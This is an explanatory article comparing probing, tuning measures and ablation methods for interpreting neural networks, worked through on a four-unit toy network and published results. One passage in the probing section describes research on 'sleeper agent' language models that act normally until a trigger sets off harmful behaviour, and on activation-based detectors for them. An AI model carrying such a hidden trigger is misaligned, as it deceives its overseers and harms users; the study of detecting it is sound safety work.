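# Comparing ablation, probing and causal intervention methods for interpreting neural networks

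## The questions the methods ask, and a small network to try them on

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure, not an engineer, sets the numbers in those steps, often billions of them, by adjusting them until the outputs come out right. Training doesn't produce an explanation of how the network gets its results, and interpretability research tries to supply one. Researchers in its mechanistic branch look inside the network and can study any one part in several ways. They can record the part's values and see what they correlate with (tuning measures and probes). They can remove the part and see what stops working (ablation), or swap in the values it takes on a different input (patching). They can also map how much the part adds to or takes away from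 the output on each input, an approach that comes from neuroscience.

These methods often give conflicting results for the same part of the same network. A probe may show that a neuron tracks whether a noun is plural, yet removing the neuron may change nothing. Much of this conflict is only apparent, because the methods test different things.

### The parts of a network

The neuron is the smallest part that researchers usually study. Bau Lab's course page *Neuron Interpretation* defines it as a single element that takes in values from several others and outputs one number. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer processes the output of the layer before it. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input, and a layer's activation is the list, or vector, of its neurons' activations. Many researchers study larger pieces, such as a channel in an image network (one filter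 applied across the whole image) or an expert (one of several sub-networks from which some models select for each piece of text). *Unit* means any piece that researchers study as one thing. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) uses "model component" in much the same sense, for anything in the network that takes in a signal, processes it and outputs an activation.

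A network can spread information across many neurons. A layer with a thousand neurons has a thousand-dimensional activation space, and each input corresponds to one point in it. A direction is a fixed vector in that space, and a step along it can slightly change the activations of hundreds of neurons. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) explains why directions are harder to search than neurons. A researcher can list the neurons and test each one, but finding a direction takes an additional method, such as training a classifier on the activations.

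The transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token's position. Every layer adds its output to this vector, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and each component's output. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) writes this as F = F₀ + Σ αᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the output direction of one component and αᵢ is the amount of it. Some of these components are attention heads, which move information between positions. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give the other tokens, then adds a mix of information from them in those proportions.

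At the end, the model converts the final vector into a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", an example from Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, a competent model gives "Paris" a higher logit than "Berlin". The margin is the correct answer's logit minus the competing answer's logit. It is positive when the model gets the question right, and it can change even when the answer stays the same, so it is a finer measure than a count of right and wrong answers.

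### Four questions about a unit

Suppose a language model has to choose between "is" and "are", and somebody suspects that one particular attention head has to do with it.

Probing tests whether the property is decodable from the head, that is, whether a small classifier (the probe) can be trained to tell from the head's activation whether the subject is singular or plural. Success shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. The same problem arises in studying brains. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite work on human vision in which an object's category could be decoded from broad parts of the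 visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorized it.

The head is necessary if the model stops choosing the right verb without it, and sufficient if changing this head alone produces the behaviour. People often confuse the two, but either can hold without the other. If two keys each open the same door, either one is sufficient and neither is necessary. A battery is necessary for a torch to light, but it isn't sufficient on its own. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) treats mistaking sufficiency for necessity as a persistent risk in patching studies. An experiment shows that changing some set of units shifts the output, and the write-up then presents that set as *the* mechanism, although other routes through the network may work equally well.

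The remaining question is on which inputs the head changes the output, and in which direction. Tests of necessity and sufficiency usually produce one average over many inputs, which can hide how the effect varies. A head that raises the margin by 2 on plural subjects and lowers it by 2 on singular ones has an average effect of zero if the two are equally common. A contribution map shows the two effects separately.

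*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows that the answers differ for real units, in a study of attention heads in three language models of seven to eight billion parameters. The clearest example is a set of five heads in Qwen2.5-7B that matters for sums with clock times. Removing the set lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, dividing the probability by about 6.5. On other kinds of prompt, the loss was at most 0.486 nats. A simple classifier could also identify the kind of problem from selected heads' activations in Qwen, with 77% to 91% accuracy. For the leading head of the five, restoring its own normal activation at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage.

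So the head looks like the place where the model stores the instruction "add" or "subtract". Quirke then moved its activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but an activation from another *subtraction* prompt raised it by 1.338, so the moved activation was not carrying "add". This is one head in one model, and Quirke does not rule out a portable "add" signal elsewhere. Still, the result shows that a unit can pass the tests for decodability and necessity without carrying the operation on its own.

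### Watching and changing

Observing a network is enough to establish that something is decodable, but finding out whether a unit is necessary or sufficient requires changing it. Causal theory distinguishes the two in its notation. P(y | u = v) is the probability of output y on the runs where unit u happens to have the value v, and P(y | do(u = v)) is the probability of y when somebody sets u to v. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, calls these "seeing" and "doing".

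The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates intervention with a gas grill. The knob and the gas connection determine the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well done the meat is. Someone who *sees* a low flame can infer that the gas is low. Someone who *sets* a low flame using kerosene and a match learns nothing about the gas, which may be on full, but the meat comes out rare in both cases. An intervention overrides the rule for one variable, leaves the other rules alone, and has effects only downstream. In a neural network, that means setting a unit's activation by hand and letting the later layers compute as usual.

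Observation alone cannot always show what causes a network's behavior, however much data is collected. Joshi and colleagues point out that a layer's activations may predict that a model will refuse a request only because something earlier in the network drives both the activations and the refusal. More data of the same kind will not distinguish this from the case where the activations cause the refusal. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) quantifies the problem for a family of small image networks, in each of which the output depends on three yes-or-no internal units. For any causal summary based only on observation, there is a network that fits all the observer's records but for which the summary gets at least 36% of the tested interventions wrong. This is a worst-case theorem about a special kind of network, so the 36% should not be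 read as a typical error rate. The more important result is that the bound holds however long the records are.

Ablation is an intervention in this sense, though the field's vocabulary tends to obscure the fact. Mueller and colleagues give one formula for a unit's effect, which is some measure of the output on an ordinary run minus the same measure under do(u = v). Setting v to zero or to the unit's mean over many inputs gives ablation, and setting it to the unit's value on another input gives patching. Millière and Buckner call ablation the simplest kind of intervention on a network, and Joshi and colleagues list it alongside patching.

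Other writers draw the lines elsewhere. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a 2025 survey, says that patching is used to find causal relationships between components, and ablation to find only their causal importance. Cirillo and colleagues build their section "Causal intervention" around activation patching and treat zero and mean ablation as ways of carrying it out. So when a paper contrasts "ablation" with "causal intervention", the second phrase most likely means patching. Both methods intervene on the network, but they differ in the value they insert.

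### The same methods in neuroscience

Nearly all of these methods have older counterparts in neuroscience. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel won a Nobel Prize for work that included recording from the visual cortex and finding cells that respond to edges. A tuning measure similarly shows which inputs an artificial neuron responds to. Probes correspond to what neuroscientists call decoding models, which predict a feature of the stimulus or task from recorded activity. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) mentions studies that decode spatial information from scans of the human hippocampus.

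Ablation corresponds to the lesion in neuroscience. Neuroscientists can study accidental brain damage or cause damage in animals. They can also silence a region briefly, with magnetic pulses through the skull or, in animals, with light aimed at genetically modified cells. The same region can look essential or dispensable depending on which method they use. Hu and colleagues describe a region in the zebra finch's brain whose sudden silencing disrupts the bird's song at once, while permanent removal causes a deficit that the bird recovers from.

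Stimulation, in which researchers force cells to fire and look for a change in behaviour, is the closest equivalent to patching, but only a rough one. Patching replaces a unit's activity with the exact activity that another input produces, and He and colleagues note that this is often technically infeasible in brains.

The contribution map combines two ideas from neuroscience, the receptive field and the projective field. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) defines a cell's receptive field as the region of stimulus space that makes the cell fire. Its projective field is the set of effects it has on the cells it feeds into. Someone who knows both when a unit is active and what it does downstream can say on which inputs it pushes the output, and in which direction.

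Artificial networks are far more convenient to experiment on than brains. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, lists the advantages in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers can record every neuron on millions of inputs, without noise, and return to the same neurons later. They can see all the connection strengths, and they can easily set a neuron to a chosen value or delete it. Different laboratories can also study the same network. For example, Olah and his collaborators all know that neuron 4c:447 in the image network InceptionV1 detects cars. Runs also repeat exactly, as long as the experimenter fixes any random choices. A researcher can therefore run the same input twice, changing a single activation the second time, and attribute the whole difference in the output to that change.

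Barrett and colleagues remark that networks have stayed hard to understand despite full experimental access, and they take that as a warning that better instruments alone will not explain the brain either. Part of the difficulty is the number of experiments needed. *Trading places*, an article in The Transmitter on what the two fields borrow from each other, cites a result that fully understanding a network's circuits can require, in the worst case, a number of silencing experiments that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Four neurons have only 16 subsets, but 300 have more subsets than there are atoms in the observable universe.

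### A network of four units

With so few units it is possible to work everything out by hand, and to know the right answer before any method has its turn. The network below has a single input, a, which is 0 or 1, equally often. Its task is to report which. It has one layer of four units:

- u1 = a
- u2 = a
- u3 = a
- u4 = 1

From these it computes a score,

s = 2·min(1, u1 + u2) + 0·u3 − u4,

where min(1, u1 + u2) means the sum of u1 and u2, capped at 1. The answer is "1" if s is positive and "0" if s is negative. A score of exactly 0 would be a tie, which never comes up as long as nobody interferes with the network.

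When a = 1, the sum u1 + u2 is 2, the cap reduces it to 1, and s = 2 − 1 = +1. When a = 0, the sum is 0 and s = 0 − 1 = −1. The network is right both times. We compute the margin by treating s as the score of "1" and fixing the score of "0" at zero. The margin is then s when the correct answer is "1" and −s when it is "0".

| Input a | u1 | u2 | u3 | u4 | Score s | Answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
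| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | "1" | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | "0" | 1 |

This network was designed rather than trained, and its peculiarities are deliberate, so it provides no evidence of how common they are in real networks. Units u1 and u2 are redundant. They carry the same value, and because of the cap, one of them at 1 adds as much to the score as both do. Unit u3 also carries that value, but the score multiplies it by zero and nothing else in the network uses it, so it cannot affect the answer. These three units have identical activations on every input, and u3 differs only in its downstream effect. Unit u4 is 1 whatever the input, so it holds no information about a, but it always subtracts 1 from the score.

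## Reading activations: tuning measures and probes

Tuning measures and probes, like any method that only records activations, give the same result for u1, u2 and u3 in the four-unit network, although u3 has no effect on the score. They need only saved activations and a set of inputs, usually labelled, so they take little compute, and researchers often start with them when studying a network.

### What a unit responds to

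Tuning measures come from neuroscience, and *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites work of this kind from as early as 1906. An artificial unit's receptive field depends partly on the network's wiring. A unit in an early layer of an image network gets its input from a small patch of pixels, so nothing outside the patch can affect it. To find what the unit responds to within the patch, researchers run thousands of images through the network, sort them by the unit's activation and look at the top ones. If these all show wheels, they call it a wheel unit. Some researchers instead construct an image, adjusting its pixels step by step to maximize the activation.

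Such pictures are persuasive, and Leavitt and Morcos warn that people tend to assume without checking that they are typical of what the unit does. They repeat an example from the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, in which a unit responds to random static, where each pixel is drawn independently from a bell curve centred on mid-grey. A procedure that searches for the ideal input may produce a plain grey square, because mid-grey is the most probable value for each pixel. But real static almost never looks like a grey square, and the images that activate the unit most are all static.

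The real images that rank highest for a unit can also mislead, because they show only its strongest responses. A unit whose twenty strongest responses are all to wheels might respond half as strongly to clocks, plates and coins, and the top twenty images would not show this.

Class selectivity takes in the whole range and reduces it to a number. *Class selectivity* means how much more a unit responds to one class of inputs than to the others, and the usual index comes from *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), which adapted it from systems neuroscience. The calculation starts with the unit's mean activation for each class across a test set. Call the highest of these means μ_max, and the mean over all the other classes μ_rest. Then

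class selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity index of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. For a channel in an image network, *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) averages the activation over all positions in the image, after the network sets negative values to zero. The index therefore runs from 0, when the mean response is the same for every class, to 1, when the unit responds to only one class.

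A unit can have a low index and still carry a lot of information. With ten equally common classes, a unit that outputs exactly 1 for the first class, 2 for the second, and so on up to 10 identifies the class perfectly, which provides 3.3 bits of information. Yet its index is only 0.33, because μ_max is 10 and μ_rest is 5. A unit that responds to only one class gets the maximum index of 1 but provides less than half a bit on average, because most of the time it only rules out that class. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* acknowledges this problem and reports similar results with mutual information (defined below) in place of the index.

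More than one index has the same name. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) defines its version using the class labels of the images that activate a neuron most, with more weight on stronger activations. The two versions can disagree widely. Suppose a unit outputs 10 on one in every hundred cat photographs and 1 on all other images. The images that activate it most are all cats, so the 2017 index is high. But its mean output is 1.09 for cats and 1 for other images, so the other index is only about 0.04. A reported selectivity is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula was used.

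In the four-unit network, with a = 1 and a = 0 as the two classes, u1, u2 and u3 each have an index of (1 − 0)/(1 + 0) = 1, and u4 has an index of 0. Ablation can test whether networks depend on their selective units.

### Training a linear probe

Tuning measures deal with one unit at a time, while a probe can use a whole layer. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, set out the standard procedure:

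1. Run labelled inputs through the trained network and save the activation vector h of the chosen layer for each one.
2. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from h, and leave the network itself unchanged.
3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on inputs that it did not see during fitting.
4. Repeat for the other layers and compare.

With two classes, the classifier is usually a logistic regression. It computes a weighted sum of the activations, w·h + b, and converts it to a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)). With more classes, there is one weighted sum per class, and the softmax function converts the sums to probabilities. Fitting finds the weights w and the constant b that make the correct labels most probable. It can't get stuck in a local optimum that is worse than the best solution, which makes results easier to compare between layers. Alain and Bengio liken probes to thermometers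 placed at many points in the network.

Probes are restricted to weighted sums because an image classifier's own last step is a linear classifier of the same form. A linear probe therefore tests whether a layer already holds the class in a form that such a step could use. Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes. Probes on the raw pixels were wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first of the network's sixteen blocks, 77% after the eighth and 31% after the last. It fell at nearly every block, although the training procedure does not require the intermediate layers to be readable in this way.

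The probe's accuracy depends on the form of the information, which improves from layer to layer. A later layer can't contain information about the photograph that an earlier one lacked, because each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output. Alain and Bengio illustrate the importance of form by comparing a picture of a lion with a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but only the picture would warn someone in time to run.

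In the four-unit network, a probe on u1 learns to output "1" when the activation is above one half, and its accuracy is 100%. Probes on u2 and the unused u3 are just as accurate, so no improvement to the probe would distinguish u3 from u1 and u2. A probe on u4 does no better than guessing, at 50%, because u4's activation is always 1, even though u4 affects every score the network produces.

### When the probe learns the task by itself

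A classifier with enough capacity can learn a great deal from its training examples alone. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much. They used probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they created a control task by randomly assigning one of the 45 tags to each distinct word and keeping it wherever the word appeared, so that "the" might be a plural noun throughout. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to represent these random tags, so a probe can only get them right by memorising each word's tag.

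Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity. (It has nothing to do with class selectivity.) On ELMo's first layer they found:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good when judged only on the real tags. But the one with 1,000 hidden neurons does almost as well on nonsense tags, so its 97.3% on the real ones is poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a similar probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task. Reducing the number of hidden neurons reliably helped, but dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to discourage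 memorisation, did not.

Control tasks can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that a probe can use this to memorise words' typical tags.

One weakness of the method is that the control score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right, which was possible only because ELMo's activations reveal which word is present. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a method that queries a language model through a prompt instead of attaching a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's standard, that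 made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper concludes that even with random labels, the control score may not come from the probe alone.

### Information that was already in the input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to control tasks for a more basic reason. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so a researcher who chooses probes by selectivity is choosing probes that are bad at memorising. Knowing a language involves a lot of memorising, and Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise it. They propose asking how much information the activations contain about the property. The standard measure is mutual information,

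I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where T is the property, R is the activation vector, H(T) is the uncertainty about T in bits beforehand, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly for a real network. But a probe's average error in bits can never be lower than H(T | R), so every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and a better probe gives a tighter one. On this view a researcher should use the most powerful probe available, which is the opposite of the usual advice.

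The argument also counts against probing itself. Pimentel and colleagues studied BERT, a language model from Google that produces a vector for each word in a sentence. Two different sentences almost never produce identical vectors, so in principle one could recover the sentence from its vectors. The vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and a perfect probe would measure a fact about English and nothing about BERT. In the four-unit network, the input a carries one bit about the right answer, and so do u1, u2 and u3. Since a probe on the raw input would score 100%, the same score on u1 is no evidence that the network has computed anything.

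Pimentel and colleagues also measured how much information BERT's vectors add over fastText, a simple baseline that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. BERT reduced it to 0.23 bits and fastText to 0.39, so BERT's gain over fastText was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. Only five of the eleven languages showed a gain on this task. All eleven showed one for grammatical dependencies, where context matters more, but the largest gain was 12%, in English.

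In theory, the losses in the other six languages can't happen, because anyone who knows BERT's vector for a word could recover the word, and with it the fastText vector. The probes failed to do this with their limited training data. So even a study designed to measure information partly measured how hard the information was to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and recommend that the field find a rigorous definition of *ease of extraction*, but they do not supply one.

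This largely clarifies what the dispute about simple and powerful probes is about. A powerful probe is better for finding out whether a layer contains a property at all, and failure with a weak one shows little. But for most networks and most properties of the input, we know before any experiment that the layer contains the property. A simple probe tests more narrowly whether the property is in a form that is easy to read. That can differ between layers, and the result is informative about the network.

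### Measuring the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a way to measure how much work it takes to predict labels from activations. Suppose Alice has both the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the labels are easy to predict from the activations, she can send very few bits.

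In the version called online coding, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without any compression, at log₂K bits per label when there are K possible labels. Both of them then train the same probe on that block. Alice uses its predictions to compress the second block, so that a label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂p bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and move on to the next block. The total is

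L = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that becomes accurate after a few examples gives a short total. One that needs most of the data to get there gives a long total, even if its final accuracy is just as high. A second version, variational coding, charges for the probe's weights directly, so a complicated probe costs more to send than a simple one.

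Voita and Titov applied both versions to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a large probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's first layer, the accuracies were fairly close, at 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones. The online code needed 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones, and the variational code needed 85 and 470. At the layer below, where ELMo looks up a vector for each word regardless of context, accuracy was misleadingly higher on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). The real tags still took fewer bits, 173 kilobits against 302. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy at this layer was higher on the random task in eight, while description length was shorter for the real task in all ten.

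The variational method also removes neurons that a probe doesn't need. On the first layer, it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 neurons each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones. Hewitt and Liang had to search by hand for a probe size that separated the tasks, whereas the variational method found a suitable size during fitting.

Description length addresses the complaint that a probe may have learned the task by itself, because whatever the probe has to learn adds to the description length. It also avoids the objection about information, because two layers with the same information can have very different description lengths. But it can't distinguish u1 from u3. Suppose Alice has 10,000 examples from the four-unit network and sends the first ten labels uncompressed, at one bit each. A probe on u1 or u3 has then learned the rule, and the other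 9,990 labels take almost no bits, so the total is little more than 10 bits. With u4, every label takes a full bit, so the total is about 10,000 bits.

### Probe weights and where the signal is

A linear probe ends up with one weight per unit, and it's tempting to read the weights as a map, with the largest weights on the units that carry the property. Neuroscientists faced the same temptation with brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show with a two-channel example why it is a mistake. Channel 1 records a signal of interest s plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. Channel 2 records only the disturbance:

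x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d.

The best decoder has weights (1, −1), since x₁ − x₂ = s. Channel 2 gets as large a weight as channel 1, even though it contains none of the signal, because the decoder uses it to cancel noise.

In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the best decoder even gives the empty channel twice the weight of the informative one, which raises the decoder's correlation with the correct label from 0.83 to 0.92. In their hypothetical case, a surgeon who uses such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

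What the surgeon needs is the *activation pattern*, which gives the strength of the signal in each channel. Haufe and colleagues prove that it follows from the weights. For a decoder with weights w and output ŝ = w·x,

a = Σₓ w / Var(ŝ),

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the channels and Var(ŝ) is the variance of the output. (For several outputs at once the formula becomes A = Σₓ W Σ_ŝ⁻¹.) Put more simply, each entry of the pattern is proportional to the covariance between one channel and the decoder's output.

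In the two-channel example, let s and d be independent, with variances 1 and 4. Channel 1 then has variance 5, channel 2 has variance 4, and their covariance is 4. Multiplying the covariance matrix by (1, −1) gives 5 − 4 = 1 for the first channel and 4 − 4 = 0 for the second. The output is s, which has variance 1, so the pattern is (1, 0).

Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on simulated recordings from 64 channels, where they knew the true pattern. The weights of an ordinary logistic regression correlated with it at only 0.44. Penalties that favour small or sparse weights, which researchers often use to make a decoder more readable, raised this to 0.76 and 0.65. After conversion, the patterns from all three decoders correlated with the truth at 0.96 or better. But if the decoder extracts the signal badly, the remaining noise shows up in the pattern too.

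In the four-unit network, which has no noise, the difficulty is redundancy. A probe on all four units can predict the answer perfectly by putting its whole weight on u1, or on u3, or by spreading it evenly over the first three, so the weights depend on details of the fitting procedure. The pattern is (1, 1, 1, 0) in every case, which correctly shows that three of the units carry the value of a. It still includes u3 because the formula uses only recorded activations.

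The distinction matters in language models because researchers often treat a probe's weight vector as *the* direction for a concept. Another popular method subtracts the average activation for one class from the average for the other. In Haufe and colleagues' two-class example, that difference is the activation pattern. The two methods can therefore produce quite different directions from the same data. The probe's weight vector is suited to detecting the concept, while the difference in averages is suited to describing how the activations change with it.

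### Confounds, and probes on new data

Testing on held-out inputs guards against a probe that has merely memorised its training examples, but not against a confound, which is another property that correlates with the probed one throughout the dataset. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. A probe for part of speech may therefore partly be detecting frequency. Doing so would also improve its score on the held-out sentences, because they contain the same correlation.

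Researchers can control for a confound once they have identified it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes use activations from a model's written-out reasoning to predict whether patching with them will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. One control therefore shuffles the success labels among activations from the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but removes any other link between activations and labels. The paper scores probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure (guessing gives 0.5). All 50 of the main probes beat their shuffled controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. Position can't explain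 that margin, but an unidentified confound could.

Good performance on data unlike the probe's training data is stronger evidence. Barez and colleagues highlight a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and others on "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular year in the prompt, sets off harmful behaviour. The researchers used pairs of prompts in which the assistant answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. They averaged the activations for each answer and used the difference between the two averages as a detector. The detector identified triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99, even though the prompts used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

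That transfer is impressive, but it may not extend to other models. MacDiarmid and colleagues think the trigger shifts these models' activations so much that the two kinds of input can be separated along many directions. If so, the detector may not have captured anything specific to danger, and it might miss a model with a subtler internal change. Barez and colleagues list auditing and early detection among the proper uses of probes but advise against judging a model's safety from probe results. They also ask researchers to report how stable a probe is across random seeds and data splits.

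The most powerful probes now are language models. In LatentQA, researchers fine-tune a language model to read another model's activations and answer questions about them in plain English. The fine-tuned model can reconstruct the original prompt from the activations and answer from that prompt instead, as Pimentel and colleagues' argument would predict. Barez and colleagues cite 2026 studies that found such failures severe and widespread in existing systems. They conclude that good answers alone do not show that the fine-tuned model has analysed what the activations represent.

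All these probes require researchers to choose a property first, whereas a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned collection. Researchers then work out what a feature stands for, often by looking at the inputs that activate it most, which carries the risks described above. Barez and colleagues list further problems, including duplicate features and collections that change with the random seed.

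*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares probes built on sparse autoencoder features with probes built on raw activations, and no method is best on every dataset. Probes built on the features might be expected to do better if those features matched the concepts that people care about. On some datasets every method scores above 0.96, while on one from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, the methods' scores range from 0.551 to 0.856. A win for either kind of probe on a single dataset is therefore weak evidence of a general advantage. An ordinary linear probe is the simpler choice for a property that a researcher can already name and label, and sparse autoencoders are more clearly useful for finding properties that nobody had thought to label.

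## Ablation: removing units and measuring the loss

Ablation can distinguish u1 and u2 from the unused u3, which no method based on recorded activations can do. A researcher removes a unit's signal, runs the network again and measures how much worse it performs. But the later layers still need a number in place of the unit's activation, and the result can depend heavily on which number the researcher chooses.

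"Ablation" has two meanings in machine learning. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to the computer scientist Allen Newell, who proposed in the 1970s to study speech-understanding systems by removing their components. Many "ablation studies" in machine-learning papers now leave a component out before training to show that it is worth including. The network can learn to compensate for the missing component during training, so these studies reveal little about what the component does in a trained network. Interpretability researchers instead remove part of a network after training, which is closer to a lesion in neuroscience.

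### The procedure

For a single unit u, the steps are:

1. Run the intact network on a set of inputs and record the margin on each.
2. Choose a stand-in value v for the unit.
3. Run the same inputs again with u set to v, and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Subtract the second margin from the first:

effect of u = margin of the intact network − margin under do(u = v).

A positive effect means the unit was helping on that input, and a negative effect means the network does better without it. Most studies then average the effect over the inputs, and many measure it using accuracy or loss (the error score that training minimizes) instead of the margin.

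Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, instead measure how far the ablated model's predictions move from the intact model's, so an ablation that corrects some of the model's mistakes also counts as damage. This measure suits a researcher who wants to explain what the model does, whether or not it is right. It also prevents gains on some inputs from cancelling losses on others, as they can when one averages margins.

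### Choosing the stand-in value

Li and Janson reserve the term *total ablation* for methods whose stand-in value contains no information about the current input. Four methods meet this condition:

- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to 0.
- **Mean ablation** sets it to the unit's average over a set of inputs.
- **Resample ablation** sets it to the value the unit takes on another, randomly chosen input.
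- **Optimal ablation** sets it to whichever constant does the least damage, a* = argminₐ E[L(M(x; u = a), M(x))]. Here M(x) is the intact model's prediction, M(x; u = a) is its prediction with the unit held at a, and L is the loss.

The first three can all raise the loss for reasons that have little to do with removing the unit. Li and Janson distinguish *deletion*, in which the network loses information it was using, from *spoofing*, in which the replacement value supplies false information. Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should end in "John". If a researcher replaces a head's activation with one from a sentence about Tom, the head no longer contributes anything about John, which is the effect the ablation is meant to measure, but it may also push the model towards "Tom".

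A stand-in value can also put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Setting a unit to 0 does this if its activation always lies between 5 and 7. Setting a unit to its mean does this if it outputs only 0 or 10 and the mean is 5. The optimal constant can also be a value that the unit never takes. Resampling always uses a value that the unit has produced, but that value may be inconsistent with what the other units have computed from the current input. The later layers were not trained on such states, so their outputs may be erratic.

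Optimal ablation does no more expected damage than resample, zero or mean ablation. A resampled value is drawn at random, independently of the current input, so its expected damage is an average over many constants. That average can't be lower than the damage from the least damaging constant, which is the one optimal ablation uses. Zero and mean ablation each use a single constant, so they can't do less damage either. Any extra damage from these three methods must come from spoofing, because the optimal constant carries no more information about the input than their replacement values do.

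Li and Janson estimated the extra damage in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, using prompts like the one about Mary and John. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Most of what the older methods measured in this model was therefore spoofing. The methods also ranked the components' importance differently. As a reference, Li and Janson replaced activations with those from the same sentence with different names, which disturbs little else. The ranking from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.907 with the reference ranking, against 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

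The optimal constant has no formula, so a researcher has to search for it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes optimal ablation and starts each search from the unit's mean. It adjusts the value by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on separate data no longer improves. This takes much more computing than setting the unit to zero.

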